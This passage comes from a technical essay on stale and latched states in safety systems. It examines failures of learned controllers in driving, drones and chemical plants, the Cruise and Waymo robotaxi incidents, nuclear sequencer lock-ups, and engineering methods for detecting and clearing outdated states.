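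The difference appears only in a comparison of light and heavy loads. The error varied by about 0.045 radians across loads in a healthy run, but by only 0.010 to 0.030 in three of the four runs that the paper counts as failures. In the fourth it varied by 0.048, about as much as in the healthy run, which is another reason to doubt the paper's failure count.

This was a silent failure but not a stale state, because the collapsed controller ignored recent history instead of acting on an old version of it. The "long memory" in the experiment was a property of the friction. The network's window covered only the last 0.2 seconds.

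### Cars that would not start again

Controllers can also learn to persist by copying a human or a program that already does the job. This method, *behaviour cloning*, trains a network on recordings of an expert's readings and actions so that it produces the same actions. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes how cars trained this way could stop in a simulated town and never set off again, which the paper calls the *inertia problem*.

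Suppose that the expert waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recording has ten frames a second. The car is stationary in about 300 frames, and the expert presses the accelerator in only the last of them. A network that learns "if the car is stopped, stay stopped" is right 299 times out of 300 without looking at the light. With *H* for a stopped car and *G* for a green light, the network should have learned the first of these rules, but it learned something closer to the second:

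$$H_{k+1} = H_k \land \lnot G_k \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_{k+1} = H_k$$

The second rule is a latch without a reset. The network had no hidden state and received only the current camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. The car's speed acted as the memory. It was zero, so the network didn't accelerate, and the speed stayed at zero.

Codevilla and colleagues counted a failure as an inertia failure if the car made no attempt to accelerate for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100. The extra data mostly repeated common situations, including waiting, and added few new cues for setting off. Most of their best results came from only 10 hours of data.

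They reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which made it rely less on the speed input. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In moderate traffic the rate hardly changed, from 54% to 56%, and some cars still got stuck.

Later researchers saw inertia as one case of a wider *copycat problem*, in which a controller repeats its previous action instead of responding to the situation. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) credits the term to work published in 2020. The 2021 paper proposes identifying the moments when the expert's action changes and giving them more weight in training. In the traffic-light example, the frame in which the car sets off would need 299 times the weight of each waiting frame to count as much as all the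 waiting frames together.

*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes two methods for making a network rely less on the past. One removes the vehicle's past positions from half of the training examples, and the other penalises the network for relying on information leaked from past actions.

### A drone that repeated its last command

These remedies don't always work. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a drone controller on about 5.5 million frames from an expert program that flew through simulated forests. On recordings it hadn't seen, the controller's typical error was only 0.02 metres per second. It then failed all 60 test flights, so its true success rate is very likely below 5%.

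Lee swapped one input at a time between frames and found that this happened because the controller had learned to repeat its last command. Changing the camera image or the destination altered the controller's command by a median of 0.01 metres per second. Changing the record of its last command altered it by 0.85 metres per second and moved it most of the way to the correct command for the other frame.

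Copying gives a good test score because the recording always supplies the expert's last command, *a\**, and an expert rarely changes course sharply from one frame to the next. In flight, the controller receives its own last command *â* instead:

$$\text{on recordings: } \hat a_t = a^*_{t-1} \approx a^*_t \qquad\qquad \text{in flight: } \hat a_t = \hat a_{t-1} = \cdots = \hat a_0$$

In the extreme case, a controller that only copies its previous command will keep repeating its first command in flight forever. The test on recordings can't reveal this because the expert has already corrected every mistake before the next frame.

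When Lee removed the last command from the inputs, the controller began copying the drone's measured velocity. Velocity contains much of the same information, as the car's speed did in the 2019 experiment. In a grid or a chemical plant, valve positions and pump speeds would also reveal past commands, so removing those commands from the inputs may not be enough to stop a controller from copying them.

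A different training method, DAgger, helped somewhat. In DAgger, the controller flies, the expert program labels each situation with what the controller should have done, and the controller then trains on those corrections. The success rate rose to 21.1% after one round but was only 12.8% after a second. Four further versions, which removed inputs, hid past motion at random or gave more weight to moments of change, had success rates of 11.1% to 15.6%. When tested on the expert's recordings, the controllers trained with DAgger still copied the previous command. Adding a separate program that overrides dangerous commands helped more than any change to the training.

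These results come from a single-author preprint in which each version was trained once and nothing in the forests moved. A second training run of the same version might have scored several points higher or lower. This makes the comparison between 12.8% and 15.6% uncertain, but it matters less for the copying, which the input swaps show directly.

### Frozen, delayed and missing readings

A faulty sensor can produce outdated inputs even if the controller has no memory. With *x* for the true value, *x̃* for what the controller receives, *t*₀ for the time of a freeze and *d* for a delay:

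$$\text{frozen: } \tilde x_t = x_{t_0} \qquad\qquad \text{delayed: } \tilde x_t = x_{t-d}$$

Dropped data is different because no value arrives, so a controller can at least detect that something is missing. The air-hockey controller faced this kind of fault when it coped with a 400-millisecond gap in its tracking. None of the experiments above compared a learned controller with a conventional one on a power grid, building, water system or process plant with a frozen or delayed sensor. Engineers may well have run such tests, but results from driving and flying can't replace them.

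A conventional controller can be less safe than a learned one. If the heater's thermometer reading freezes at one degree below the target, an integrator whose total changes by 0.05% of full power per degree per second will add 3 percentage points a minute. The heater then goes from 40% to full power in 20 minutes and stays there, however hot the tank gets. A memoryless learned controller with that thermometer as its only input would keep the heater at 40%. If the reading froze exactly at the target, both controllers would hold their output.

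Learned controllers usually have more inputs, which could help or hurt. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that a thermostat needs only one sensor per zone, while additional sensors allow wider use of learned models. It also describes detecting a faulty sensor by predicting its reading from healthy sensors at the same moment, which works only if the sensors overlap. A controller with fifty sensors has more sensors that can freeze than a thermostat does, but it also has more evidence that one of them is wrong. Whether it uses that evidence depends on whether its training included frozen sensors.

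Delays have a limit that applies to any controller. Suppose that each correction removes a share *g* of the error measured *d* steps ago:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - g\,x_{k-d}, \qquad \text{stable only if } 0 < g < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right)$$

If the controller removes half of the measured error at each step (*g* = 0.5), the system settles with a delay of up to two steps. With a delay of three steps, the limit on *g* falls to 0.445, so the swings grow. A neural network that responds the same way near the target has the same limit, but its *g* is not listed as a setting.

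Delays can also invalidate a proof. Lee's design included a braking rule proven to stop the drone in the free space ahead. But the simulated drone took 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a command and then responded gradually, which violated one of the proof's assumptions.

### Do separately trained controllers fail together?

If a plant used two learned controllers as redundant channels, the important number would be how often both fail on the same demand. Lee doesn't report this for the drones, but the published figures make it possible to work it out for the first two DAgger versions. Of 180 missions, one version completed 38 and the other 23. Lee's statistical test of the difference gives a probability of 0.0315, and only one overlap fits that value:

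| | Second version succeeds | Second version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First version succeeds** | 9 | 29 |
| **First version fails** | 14 | 128 |

If the failures were independent, both versions would fail on about 124 missions, so 128 is only 3% more. This isn't comparable to the tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson found among student programs, because the drones failed so often that even complete overlap would have produced only 142 joint failures, 15% more than expected if failures were independent. Programs that almost never fail have room for a much larger excess.

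Both versions succeeded on nine of the same missions, against about five expected by chance, which suggests that some missions were easier for both. If a perfect switch had always chosen the version that would succeed, the pair would have completed 52 missions, or 29%. Both versions learned from the same expert program, so we can infer little from the result about controllers from unrelated suppliers.

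Retraining a controller with only the random seed changed can alter how it fails. Codevilla and colleagues compared two driving networks that differed only in their seed. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. The arm controllers also ranged from very good to worse than fixed gains after identical training. Two separately trained networks could therefore compensate for some of each other's failures, unlike two copies of the same trained network.

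The copying shortcut is a better candidate for a shared failure, because the training data rewarded it in every version of the drone controller and it persisted through several changes of method. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a sudden change after a long steady period is a difficult demand for any network trained on mostly steady recordings, even if each network is trained with different random numbers.

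Researchers can measure correlated errors more easily in classifiers and language models, because they can give every model the same questions and count the shared wrong answers. This count can suggest that the same cases are difficult for models with similar training data. It can't provide a joint failure rate for controllers, because once two controllers choose different actions, the plant moves to a different state under each and they no longer receive the same inputs. The duration of an error also matters, since a plant may tolerate a wrong action for a second but not for a minute. To measure joint failure, researchers would run both controllers on the same demands and count the runs in which neither kept the plant safe.

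### The chain that nobody has tested from end to end

In a learned version of the Vogtle lock-up, a brief event would change the controller's hidden state, the state would persist after the event ended, the controller would then miss a later demand, and no alarm would reveal the problem beforehand. None of these experiments tests all four parts together.

The stopped cars come closest in behaviour. After the red light ended, the car stayed stopped and missed the next signal to move. But the condition persisted in the car's speed rather than in a hidden state, and anyone watching could see that the car wasn't moving. The dark-room agents come closest in mechanism, because Wang and colleagues changed the agent's memory itself and its behaviour changed too. But their task had no alarms and no safety function that normally stands idle.

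A suitable experiment would need three sets of simulated runs that all end with the same emergency. In the first set, the grid fails briefly an hour before the emergency, then recovers. In the second, nothing happens beforehand. The third has the same grid failure, but just before the emergency the researchers replace the controller's memory with one from an undisturbed run. If the controller misses the emergency only in the first set, its memory is responsible. The simulation should also include the plant's ordinary alarms, to show whether operators would have had any warning.

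Many successful runs would not prove such a controller safe. If it handles the emergency in all 3,000 runs, the chance of failure under the tested conditions is probably below one in 1,000. But the breaker fault at Turkey Point occurred only if a signal arrived within one particular half-second. If a learned controller had a single half-second weakness in an hour of possible timings, a randomly timed event would hit it once in 7,200 runs on average, and 3,000 runs would miss it about two times out of three.

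## Learned controllers in service

Learned controllers already operate valves in chemical plants and drive taxis through cities. The published accounts of the plant controllers describe successes and come mostly from the companies that sell and use them. Much more is known about robotaxi failures, because they happened in front of witnesses and led to a recall, public hearings and outside investigations.

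### Two valves on a distillation column

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. At the Yokkaichi plant in Japan, ENEOS Materials uses one to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The liquid in the column has to stay close to a set level, and the company wants to heat it with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or snow can upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Conventional automation couldn't maintain it, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

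The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) announced that a learned controller had run the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The controller sets the valves directly. It was trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, who described how the company introduced it:

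1. The controller trained on a simulator of the plant.
2. Engineers checked its behaviour against plant data. If they couldn't explain an action, or the energy saving was unclear, they sent it back for more training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its suggestions and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system.
4. The controller then took over the valves.

Fixed rules limit what the controller may do. The plant's alarms, emergency shutdown system and interlocks (which block an action unless certain conditions hold) still work. Operators can also switch the controller off and go back to conventional operation.

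Nobody took manual control during the 35 days, but some operators wanted to. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They later grew comfortable with it. Their trust seems to have been justified, but if operators expect strange valve movements from a healthy controller, a strange movement no longer warns them that something is wrong.

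### Four years without a reported problem

Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of tests. The controller had used 40% less steam than manual control, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C. By the time of Sakura's talk in 2026, it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. These are the companies' own results, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage of the talk.

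The accounts also disagree about whether this was one controller. The 2023 announcement says that the same model could remain in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The later customer story says that a new, more stable version started work after a shutdown, in April 2022. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. In that case, the four-year record covers at least two versions, and the first version's good record doesn't fully apply to the second.

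Four years is also a short time for measuring rare failures. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in time *T* is e^(−λT). The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{3.0}{T} = \frac{3.0}{4\ \text{years}} = 0.75\ \text{per year}$$

Four years without a failure is therefore compatible with a rate of one failure every sixteen months. One column would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the value in the earlier example of a protection channel.

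Yokogawa doesn't say in its announcements whether the controller carries memory from one decision to the next. If it does, a stale state should be fairly easy to detect in this column. The plant needs the controller all the time, unlike a standby diesel, so an outdated valve position should soon change the liquid level, and operators or alarms would notice. A stale state that kept the level steady but wasted steam could last much longer, because the product would still be good and no alarm would sound.

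### Direct control and advice

Yokogawa offers AI in three roles, which differ in what stands between the AI and the plant:

| Role | What the AI produces | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous control | Valve positions | The valves move |
| Support for automated areas | Target values | A conventional controller works towards them |
| Support for operators | Suggested target values | A person decides whether to use them |

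A stale state could cause problems in any of these roles. If the conventional controller received outdated targets, it would follow them correctly and bring the plant to the wrong operating point. A person can reject a bad suggestion, but may not check it closely after accepting hundreds of good ones.

The largest step since Yokkaichi is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports that several learned controllers there work together to remove acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. Like the Yokkaichi controller, they control the process directly, and they use the same algorithm. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering, they trained on a simulator, and Yokogawa then connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions would still apply. *Yokogawa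 Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5% in electricity.

If several controllers trained on a simulator that was wrong about some part of the process, they may all have learned the same error. They also affect each other, since one controller's action changes the readings that another receives. A stale state in one could therefore lead the others to make poor decisions from accurate measurements.

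### A safety manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

Robotaxis combine learned parts with rules written by engineers. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, used a learned model in its cars to predict where pedestrians would go. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the event from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. These are the main steps, timed from the moment the car hit her:

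| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human driver in the next lane hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane. Braking now would avoid hitting her |
| −0.25 | The car sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
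| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, which slows it down |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved again. After a collision, the software chose between pulling out of traffic and staying still, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified this impact as a side collision, so it chose to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent also found that the software had the car's location wrong. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

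Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because a car stopped in traffic can cause a second crash. In this case, the manoeuvre dragged an injured person about 20 feet (6 metres). The car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving, and remote assistance staff connected after it had started moving, so they could not have prevented it.

The car stopped because a wheel was slipping, and it still hadn't detected the person underneath. Without the slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Nuclear designers let protective actions run to completion, but here interrupting the pull-over limited the harm. A pull-over is safe only if the car has correct information about what is around and under it, and a collision is likely to make that information wrong.

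### Was the pedestrian forgotten?

Koopman writes that the car acted in a way consistent with "forgetting" the pedestrian, which is a description of its behaviour, not a finding about a hidden state. Exponent reported no hardware or software failure, although a system can be inadequate even if no part of it fails. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to the car's cameras throughout, but the software detected them only briefly after the impact and didn't identify them.

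The collision type wasn't a stale state either, because the software misclassified the collision from the start. Losing track of the pedestrian was closer to the failure of the Salem relays, which dropped a state that was still valid. The car would probably have done better if it had remembered her after she disappeared from view, until something showed that she was safe.

All 950 units covered by the recall had the same weakness because they ran the same collision software. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each car drove 100 miles a day, a figure chosen for illustration, the fleet would cover 95,000 miles a day and have one such collision every three and a half months to three years. An error too rare to appear in one car's tests can therefore be frequent across a fleet. But because the cars shared software,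 a single update could correct them all.

### Hundreds of taxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Cars run by Waymo, another robotaxi company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its plan. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of requests formed and some cars waited in place for an answer.

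The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages, based on Waymo's own data. The figure counts stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of about two stoppages each. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to confuse stoppages with cars. Dividing the stoppages by the 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a failure rate, because a car that waited three minutes and then crossed could count in both.

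Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A simple model shows why such a service can work well for years and then fail suddenly. Let *r* be the number of requests per minute, *c* the number of assistants on duty and *s* the minutes each request takes. The backlog *B* changes each minute as follows:

$$B_{k+1} = \max\!\left(0,\; B_k + r - \frac{c}{s}\right)$$

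Suppose that all 70 assistants are on duty and each request takes one minute, so they can handle 70 requests a minute. No backlog builds up at 60 requests a minute, but at 90 a backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant. These rates are invented, but a capacity limit of this kind would explain why, as Waymo says, the same procedure had worked in smaller outages.

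Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting requests could make the delays longer. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car can't move even after an assistant answers its request, so assistants would need to free the cars in a particular order.

During the outage, SFCTA reports, at least 63 cars had to be retrieved manually. At least three hindered emergency crews, and one of those delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The surge that stopped the cars also slowed the hotline the city used to get them moved.

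### Neither stopping nor moving is always safe

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalled cars appeared to result from an "operational management failure", not a software failure. Waymo's explanation supports him, since each car followed its instructions when it asked for help and waited. Human drivers faced the same dark signals but did not depend on remote help. The weakness was that all the cars had the same instructions and shared one group of assistants, so a single outage put hundreds of cars in difficulty and overloaded the assistants.

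The procedure was out of date. Waymo introduced it as a precaution early in its deployment, and by December 2025 the fleet had outgrown it. Nothing in Waymo's account points to a stale hidden state, because the signals were still dark while the cars waited, so they still had reason to ask.

After the Cruise crash, Koopman recommended that a car wait briefly for remote assistance before moving again. That advice is still reasonable after the San Francisco outage, but the wait is brief only if someone is free to respond. Koopman also thinks criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have led Cruise's engineers to make their cars move again so soon. If so, the effort to stop cars from blocking traffic helped cause them to move when they should have waited.

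Waymo can now send its whole fleet a message about a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark junctions without requesting confirmation. This message is a new stored state that needs a reset, but Waymo does not describe what ends it. If it stayed active after the power returned, cars might mistake a single broken signal for part of a regional outage and skip a check they would otherwise make. A false message could also affect every car at once.

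### What the companies disclosed

Both robotaxi companies were slow to give the public important facts. On the day after the crash, Cruise sent the federal road safety regulator a required report that left out the dragging, as did a second report eight days later. The regulator received a written account of it only on 2 November. According to Koopman, more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the time the company first met officials and journalists. City officials saw the full video on 3 October, but journalists saw a version that ended at the impact. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its permits partly because the state said the company had failed to disclose the dragging.

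Waymo initially refused to release the number of stoppages, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for this. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covered the dispute in January. At the city's hearing in March, Waymo still wouldn't say how long its cars had blocked traffic. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the state regulator that San Francisco's records couldn't fully show the effect on emergency services.

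These failures blocked public streets or injured someone, and people filmed them. The public doesn't see a controller wasting steam inside a chemical plant. American nuclear plants must report many equipment problems even if nobody is hurt, but a chemical company has less reason to publish a fault that did no harm.

### Why a stale state might never reach the public record

None of these accounts blames a failure on a learned controller's stale hidden state. That is weak evidence that such failures don't happen, because several things have to go right before anyone could read about one. Let *n* be the number of plants, *y* the years each has run and λ the failures per plant per year. The expected number of public reports is then:

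$$E = n\,y\,\lambda \times p_{\text{noticed}} \times p_{\text{traced}} \times p_{\text{published}}$$

Suppose ten plants run learned controllers for four years and each has a stale-state failure once in ten years, making four failures in total. If staff notice half of them, trace a tenth of those to the controller's memory and publish a quarter of what they trace, the expected number of reports is 0.05, and there is about a 95% chance of no report. These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to think that each one is small.

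Few plants yet use learned controllers. Based on a search of public sources, Yokogawa described the 2023 adoption at Yokkaichi as the first in the world in which reinforcement learning formally took direct control of a plant. Experience with chemical plants and taxis is also weak evidence about learned control in power grids, reactors or data centres, which have different equipment and protection.

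ENEOS Materials was right to keep conventional safeguards, which make failures less harmful, but they also make failures harder to recognise. If a stale controller let the column's level rise too far, an alarm would sound and an operator might switch to manual control. The plant's records would then show a high level and a change of mode, but not what was in the controller's memory. They would look much the same after a bad sensor reading or a sudden rainstorm.

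Tracing the failure to its cause would require a log of the hidden state. The log would need little storage, since a controller with 512 hidden numbers, running at ten steps a second and using four bytes for each number, would produce less than 2 gigabytes a day. But a plant has to start recording before anything goes wrong. If the controller's memory is empty at each start, restarting it would erase both the stale state and the evidence, as cycling the sequencer's power did at Vogtle.

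## Ways to detect and clear an outdated state

Engineers can detect a stale state by checking how old stored information is or comparing what equipment is doing with what the plant needs. Clearing it is harder, because a reset may also end a protective action that is still necessary.

### Age limits and message counters

A *timestamp* records when a sensor took a reading. The receiver subtracts it from the current time and rejects the reading if the difference exceeds an age limit *A*:

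$$\text{accept the reading only if}\quad t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{reading}} \le A$$

With a limit on the age of readings, the Wenzhou controller could have treated the track section as occupied after the readings stopped. The limit has to allow for normal delays but be short enough that the process can't change dangerously before it expires. For example, a train at 200 km/h travels more than half a kilometre in ten seconds.

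An age check can fail if the clocks disagree or if the checking program stops, which could happen to the Boeing 787's monitor. Designers also have to decide what replaces an expired value. On Qantas flight 72, the stored angle of attack expired on schedule and the computers replaced it with a false one.

A *sequence counter* increases by one with every message, so a repeated number reveals an old message and a gap reveals a lost one. If a faulty network switch on a 787 resent old flight data, the displays could use a counter to reject it. A counter doesn't reveal a steady delay, because messages that all arrive ten seconds late are still in order. Counters also start again when they run out of numbers. An 8-bit counter has 256 values, so at ten messages a second it repeats every 25.6 seconds, and a message exactly that old has the expected number.

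### A heartbeat that continues while the value is frozen

A *heartbeat* is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A *watchdog timer* restarts its countdown at each heartbeat. If the countdown reaches zero, the watchdog raises an alarm or moves equipment to a safe position.

In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took nearly an hour and a half to realise that their alarm program had stalled. If the program had sent a heartbeat after processing each batch of events, a watchdog with a one-minute timeout would have warned them almost at once. But a heartbeat sent by a separate part of the program could have continued throughout the stall.

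Suppose that one program reads a tank's temperature and writes it to shared memory. Every second, another program copies the value into a message, adds the time and a counter, and sends it to the control room as a heartbeat. At noon the measuring program stalls, while the tank is warming by 0.5°C a minute:

| Message sent | Counter | Timestamp | Temperature sent | True temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
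| 12:00:00 | 100 | 12:00:00 | 80°C | 80°C |
| 12:10:00 | 700 | 12:10:00 | 80°C | 85°C |
| 12:30:00 | 1,900 | 12:30:00 | 80°C | 95°C |

The heartbeat, counter and timestamp all appear normal while the tank gets 15 degrees hotter. To fix this, the measuring program should add the timestamp when it takes the reading. If the last reading was taken at 12:00:00, the timestamp then stays at that time, and a five-second age limit rejects the value from 12:00:06 onward.

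That wouldn't help if the sensor itself had stuck, because the measuring program would put a new timestamp on the same wrong value every second. Engineers can instead look for readings that are too steady. If noise makes 40% of a healthy sensor's readings differ from the previous one, and the changes are independent, the chance that the next 30 readings all match the current one is:

$$0.6^{30} \approx 2\times10^{-7}$$

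At one reading a second, an alarm triggered by 30 such matches would give a false alarm about once every four months. But if the sensor rounds to whole degrees, a healthy reading might not change for hours, and the check would be useless.

A watchdog that acts on equipment also needs a safe state to put it in. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for staff who review digital systems, gives the example of a watchdog that doesn't depend on the system's software and puts equipment in its safe state. The safe state of a reactor trip breaker is open. A diesel generator has no state that is always safe, since running it may damage the engine and stopping it may leave a bus without power.

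### Comparing the demand with the result

At Shearon Harris, a reactor trip breaker stayed closed for about 22 seconds before the operators discovered it. A circuit could have raised an alarm much sooner by comparing the trip signal with the breaker's position. With *D* for the demand, *P* for equipment in the required position and τ for the time it needs to get there:

$$\text{alarm if}\quad D \land \lnot P \quad\text{lasts longer than } \tau$$

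*D* must be the plant's demand, not the controller's command. At Turkey Point, the faulty sequencer never sent the injection pump a start command. Comparing the command with the pump's state would have shown no mismatch, because the pump was idle. If the pump's state had been compared with the safety injection signal instead, an alarm would have sounded soon after the pump missed its three-second start time.

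*P* also needs an independent source. On the Cambrian line, one software fault affected both the speed restrictions and the display that signallers used to check them. At Kewaunee, remote indications wrongly showed that a sequencer had reset. The NRC warns that operators may take longer to correct a partial actuation that is wrongly shown as successful than a complete failure to send the signal. A flow measurement is better evidence than a pump's running light, because the pump may be running against a closed valve.

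### How long to hold a protective action

Automatic expiry clears a state without waiting for an operator. If Vogtle's sequencer had withdrawn its start signal after two and a half minutes and sent a new one, the locked timer would have reset and the diesel could have been started again. A time limit would have been less useful at Turkey Point because the test steps lasted about an hour, and a limit that long would have been far too long for an accident. Cancelling the inhibit whenever the test ended would have worked better.

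Time alone is poor evidence that a danger has passed. The failed accelerometer on Malaysia Airlines flight 124 was still faulty after four years.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is still present, *C*_d the harm from dropping protection too soon and *C*_h the harm from holding it too long. Holding is better as long as:

$$p\,C_d > (1-p)\,C_h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_h}{C_h + C_d}$$

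Suppose that dropping protection too soon is 1,000 times as harmful as holding it too long, and that *p* starts at 1 and halves every ten minutes. The rule is then to hold for about 100 minutes. If the held state also blocks the plant's last power supply, the two harms might be equal, in which case the rule is to hold for only ten minutes.

Designers rarely know these numbers, and a fresh measurement can change *p* far more than waiting does. But the calculation shows why a latch that is sensible in one situation can be dangerous in another, even if the original danger is equally likely to remain in both.

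### The argument against an easy reset

Vogtle's operators had no procedure for clearing the lock-up, which suggests that resets should be obvious and easy to use. NRC's *Issue 8* raises the opposite concern.

Reviews of events up to October 1980 found a high rate of unnecessary safety injections at American pressurised-water reactors, especially those made by Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox. Injection adds boron, which the plant must remove before restarting, so operators wanted to stop unnecessary injections quickly. They generally did so within 1 to 8 minutes, after checking other instruments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission feared that repeated false injections could condition operators to stop an injection that the core needed, although it considered this effect hard to quantify.

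If 19 in 20 injections are unnecessary, an operator who always stops them is right 95% of the time but gets no practice at recognising the one that is needed.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required plants to include criteria for ending injection in their emergency procedures. Operators at Surry 2 in August 1980 and H. B. Robinson in January 1981 still ended injections in less than two minutes, which seemed too short for a thorough check. Robinson's criteria were in its procedure for a loss-of-coolant accident, which operators would use only after deciding that the injection wasn't spurious. They had no specific criteria for that decision.

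The NRC suggested a diagnostic tool for deciding whether an injection was needed, and a recovery procedure that would keep later automatic injections available. The procedure matters because the Westinghouse reset relay blocks those later injections. The agency then closed the issue because a wider programme to improve emergency procedures already covered it.

Another approach is to reduce the number of false injections. Babcock & Wilcox plants had many of them, partly because operators routinely started injection pumps by hand after a reactor trip. The operators apparently stopped doing this, and the rate then fell significantly. The owner of Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania proposed replacing several steam-line triggers with one, low steam pressure.

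The NRC's objection applies most strongly to resets that let operators stop a protective action. At Vogtle, the operators needed to clear a latch so that a protective action could start. An easier reset there might have led them to restart a damaged engine repeatedly, but designers could prevent that by limiting the number of attempts.

### Testing the second demand

An ordinary test triggers the equipment, confirms that it starts and returns it to normal. A test for stale states has to continue through a second demand:

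1. Trigger the protective action.
2. Interrupt it partway, for example by tripping the diesel or cutting off grid power.
3. Reset only what operators would reset in an emergency.
4. Send another demand without switching the controller's power off and on.
5. Confirm that water is flowing or that the bus has voltage.

At Vogtle, staff could have exposed the lock-up by tripping the diesel while its bus had no other supply, then trying to restart it. The reactor's cooling would have needed a separate supply during the test.

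Nobody can test every sequence of this kind in a complicated system. With ten on-off inputs and three steps, the number of sequences is:

$$2^{10\times3} \approx 1.1\times10^9$$

The tests would take 34 years at one second each, even without varying the timing. The NRC lets an applicant rule out a shared design fault by testing alone only if the tests cover every possible sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every transition between modes. It acknowledges that few digital systems are simple enough for this. Engineers therefore have to choose sequences by tracing the logic, and may miss a sequence that the designers also overlooked.

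### Diversity and the NRC's 2023 policy

*Diversity* means building redundant equipment with different technology, logic or sensors, so that one design mistake doesn't disable all of it. This lowers the beta factor. At Turkey Point, a separate relay circuit to start the injection pumps directly would not have contained the sequencers' self-test error.

NRC reviewers check that each diverse part can perform the safety function alone, and that the parts don't share power supplies, memory or maintenance tools whose failure could disable them all. But diversity may not help if every team works from the same incomplete requirement, as with the delayed loss of grid power.

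An earlier NRC policy, set in 1993, required a diverse means of protection whenever a postulated common-mode failure could disable a safety function. The Commission relaxed this in May 2023, in a decision known as SRM-SECY-22-0076. Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, sets out the revised policy in four points:

- The applicant must assess the plant's diversity and layers of defence in a way that matches the risk significance of the digital system.
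- It must analyse each postulated common-cause failure using realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach or both.
- It must show that it can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure is not risk significant. If it can't show either, it must provide a diverse means of protection.
- The control room must have independent and diverse displays and manual controls for critical safety functions, unless another approach is equally safe.

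The new policy lets plants concentrate on the failures that matter most. Its weakness is that someone has to estimate the risk from undiscovered design mistakes. According to the NRC's own guidance, traditional design analysis can't predict how likely these failures are. Researchers had to rely on expert judgement for the sequencer lock-up in *Issue 171*.

The guidance also allows an applicant that uses realistic assumptions to analyse each initiating event separately. For example, an assessment of a loss of grid power doesn't have to assume another accident at the same time. A leak followed by a power loss could therefore go unassessed unless the plant's other safety analyses cover it.

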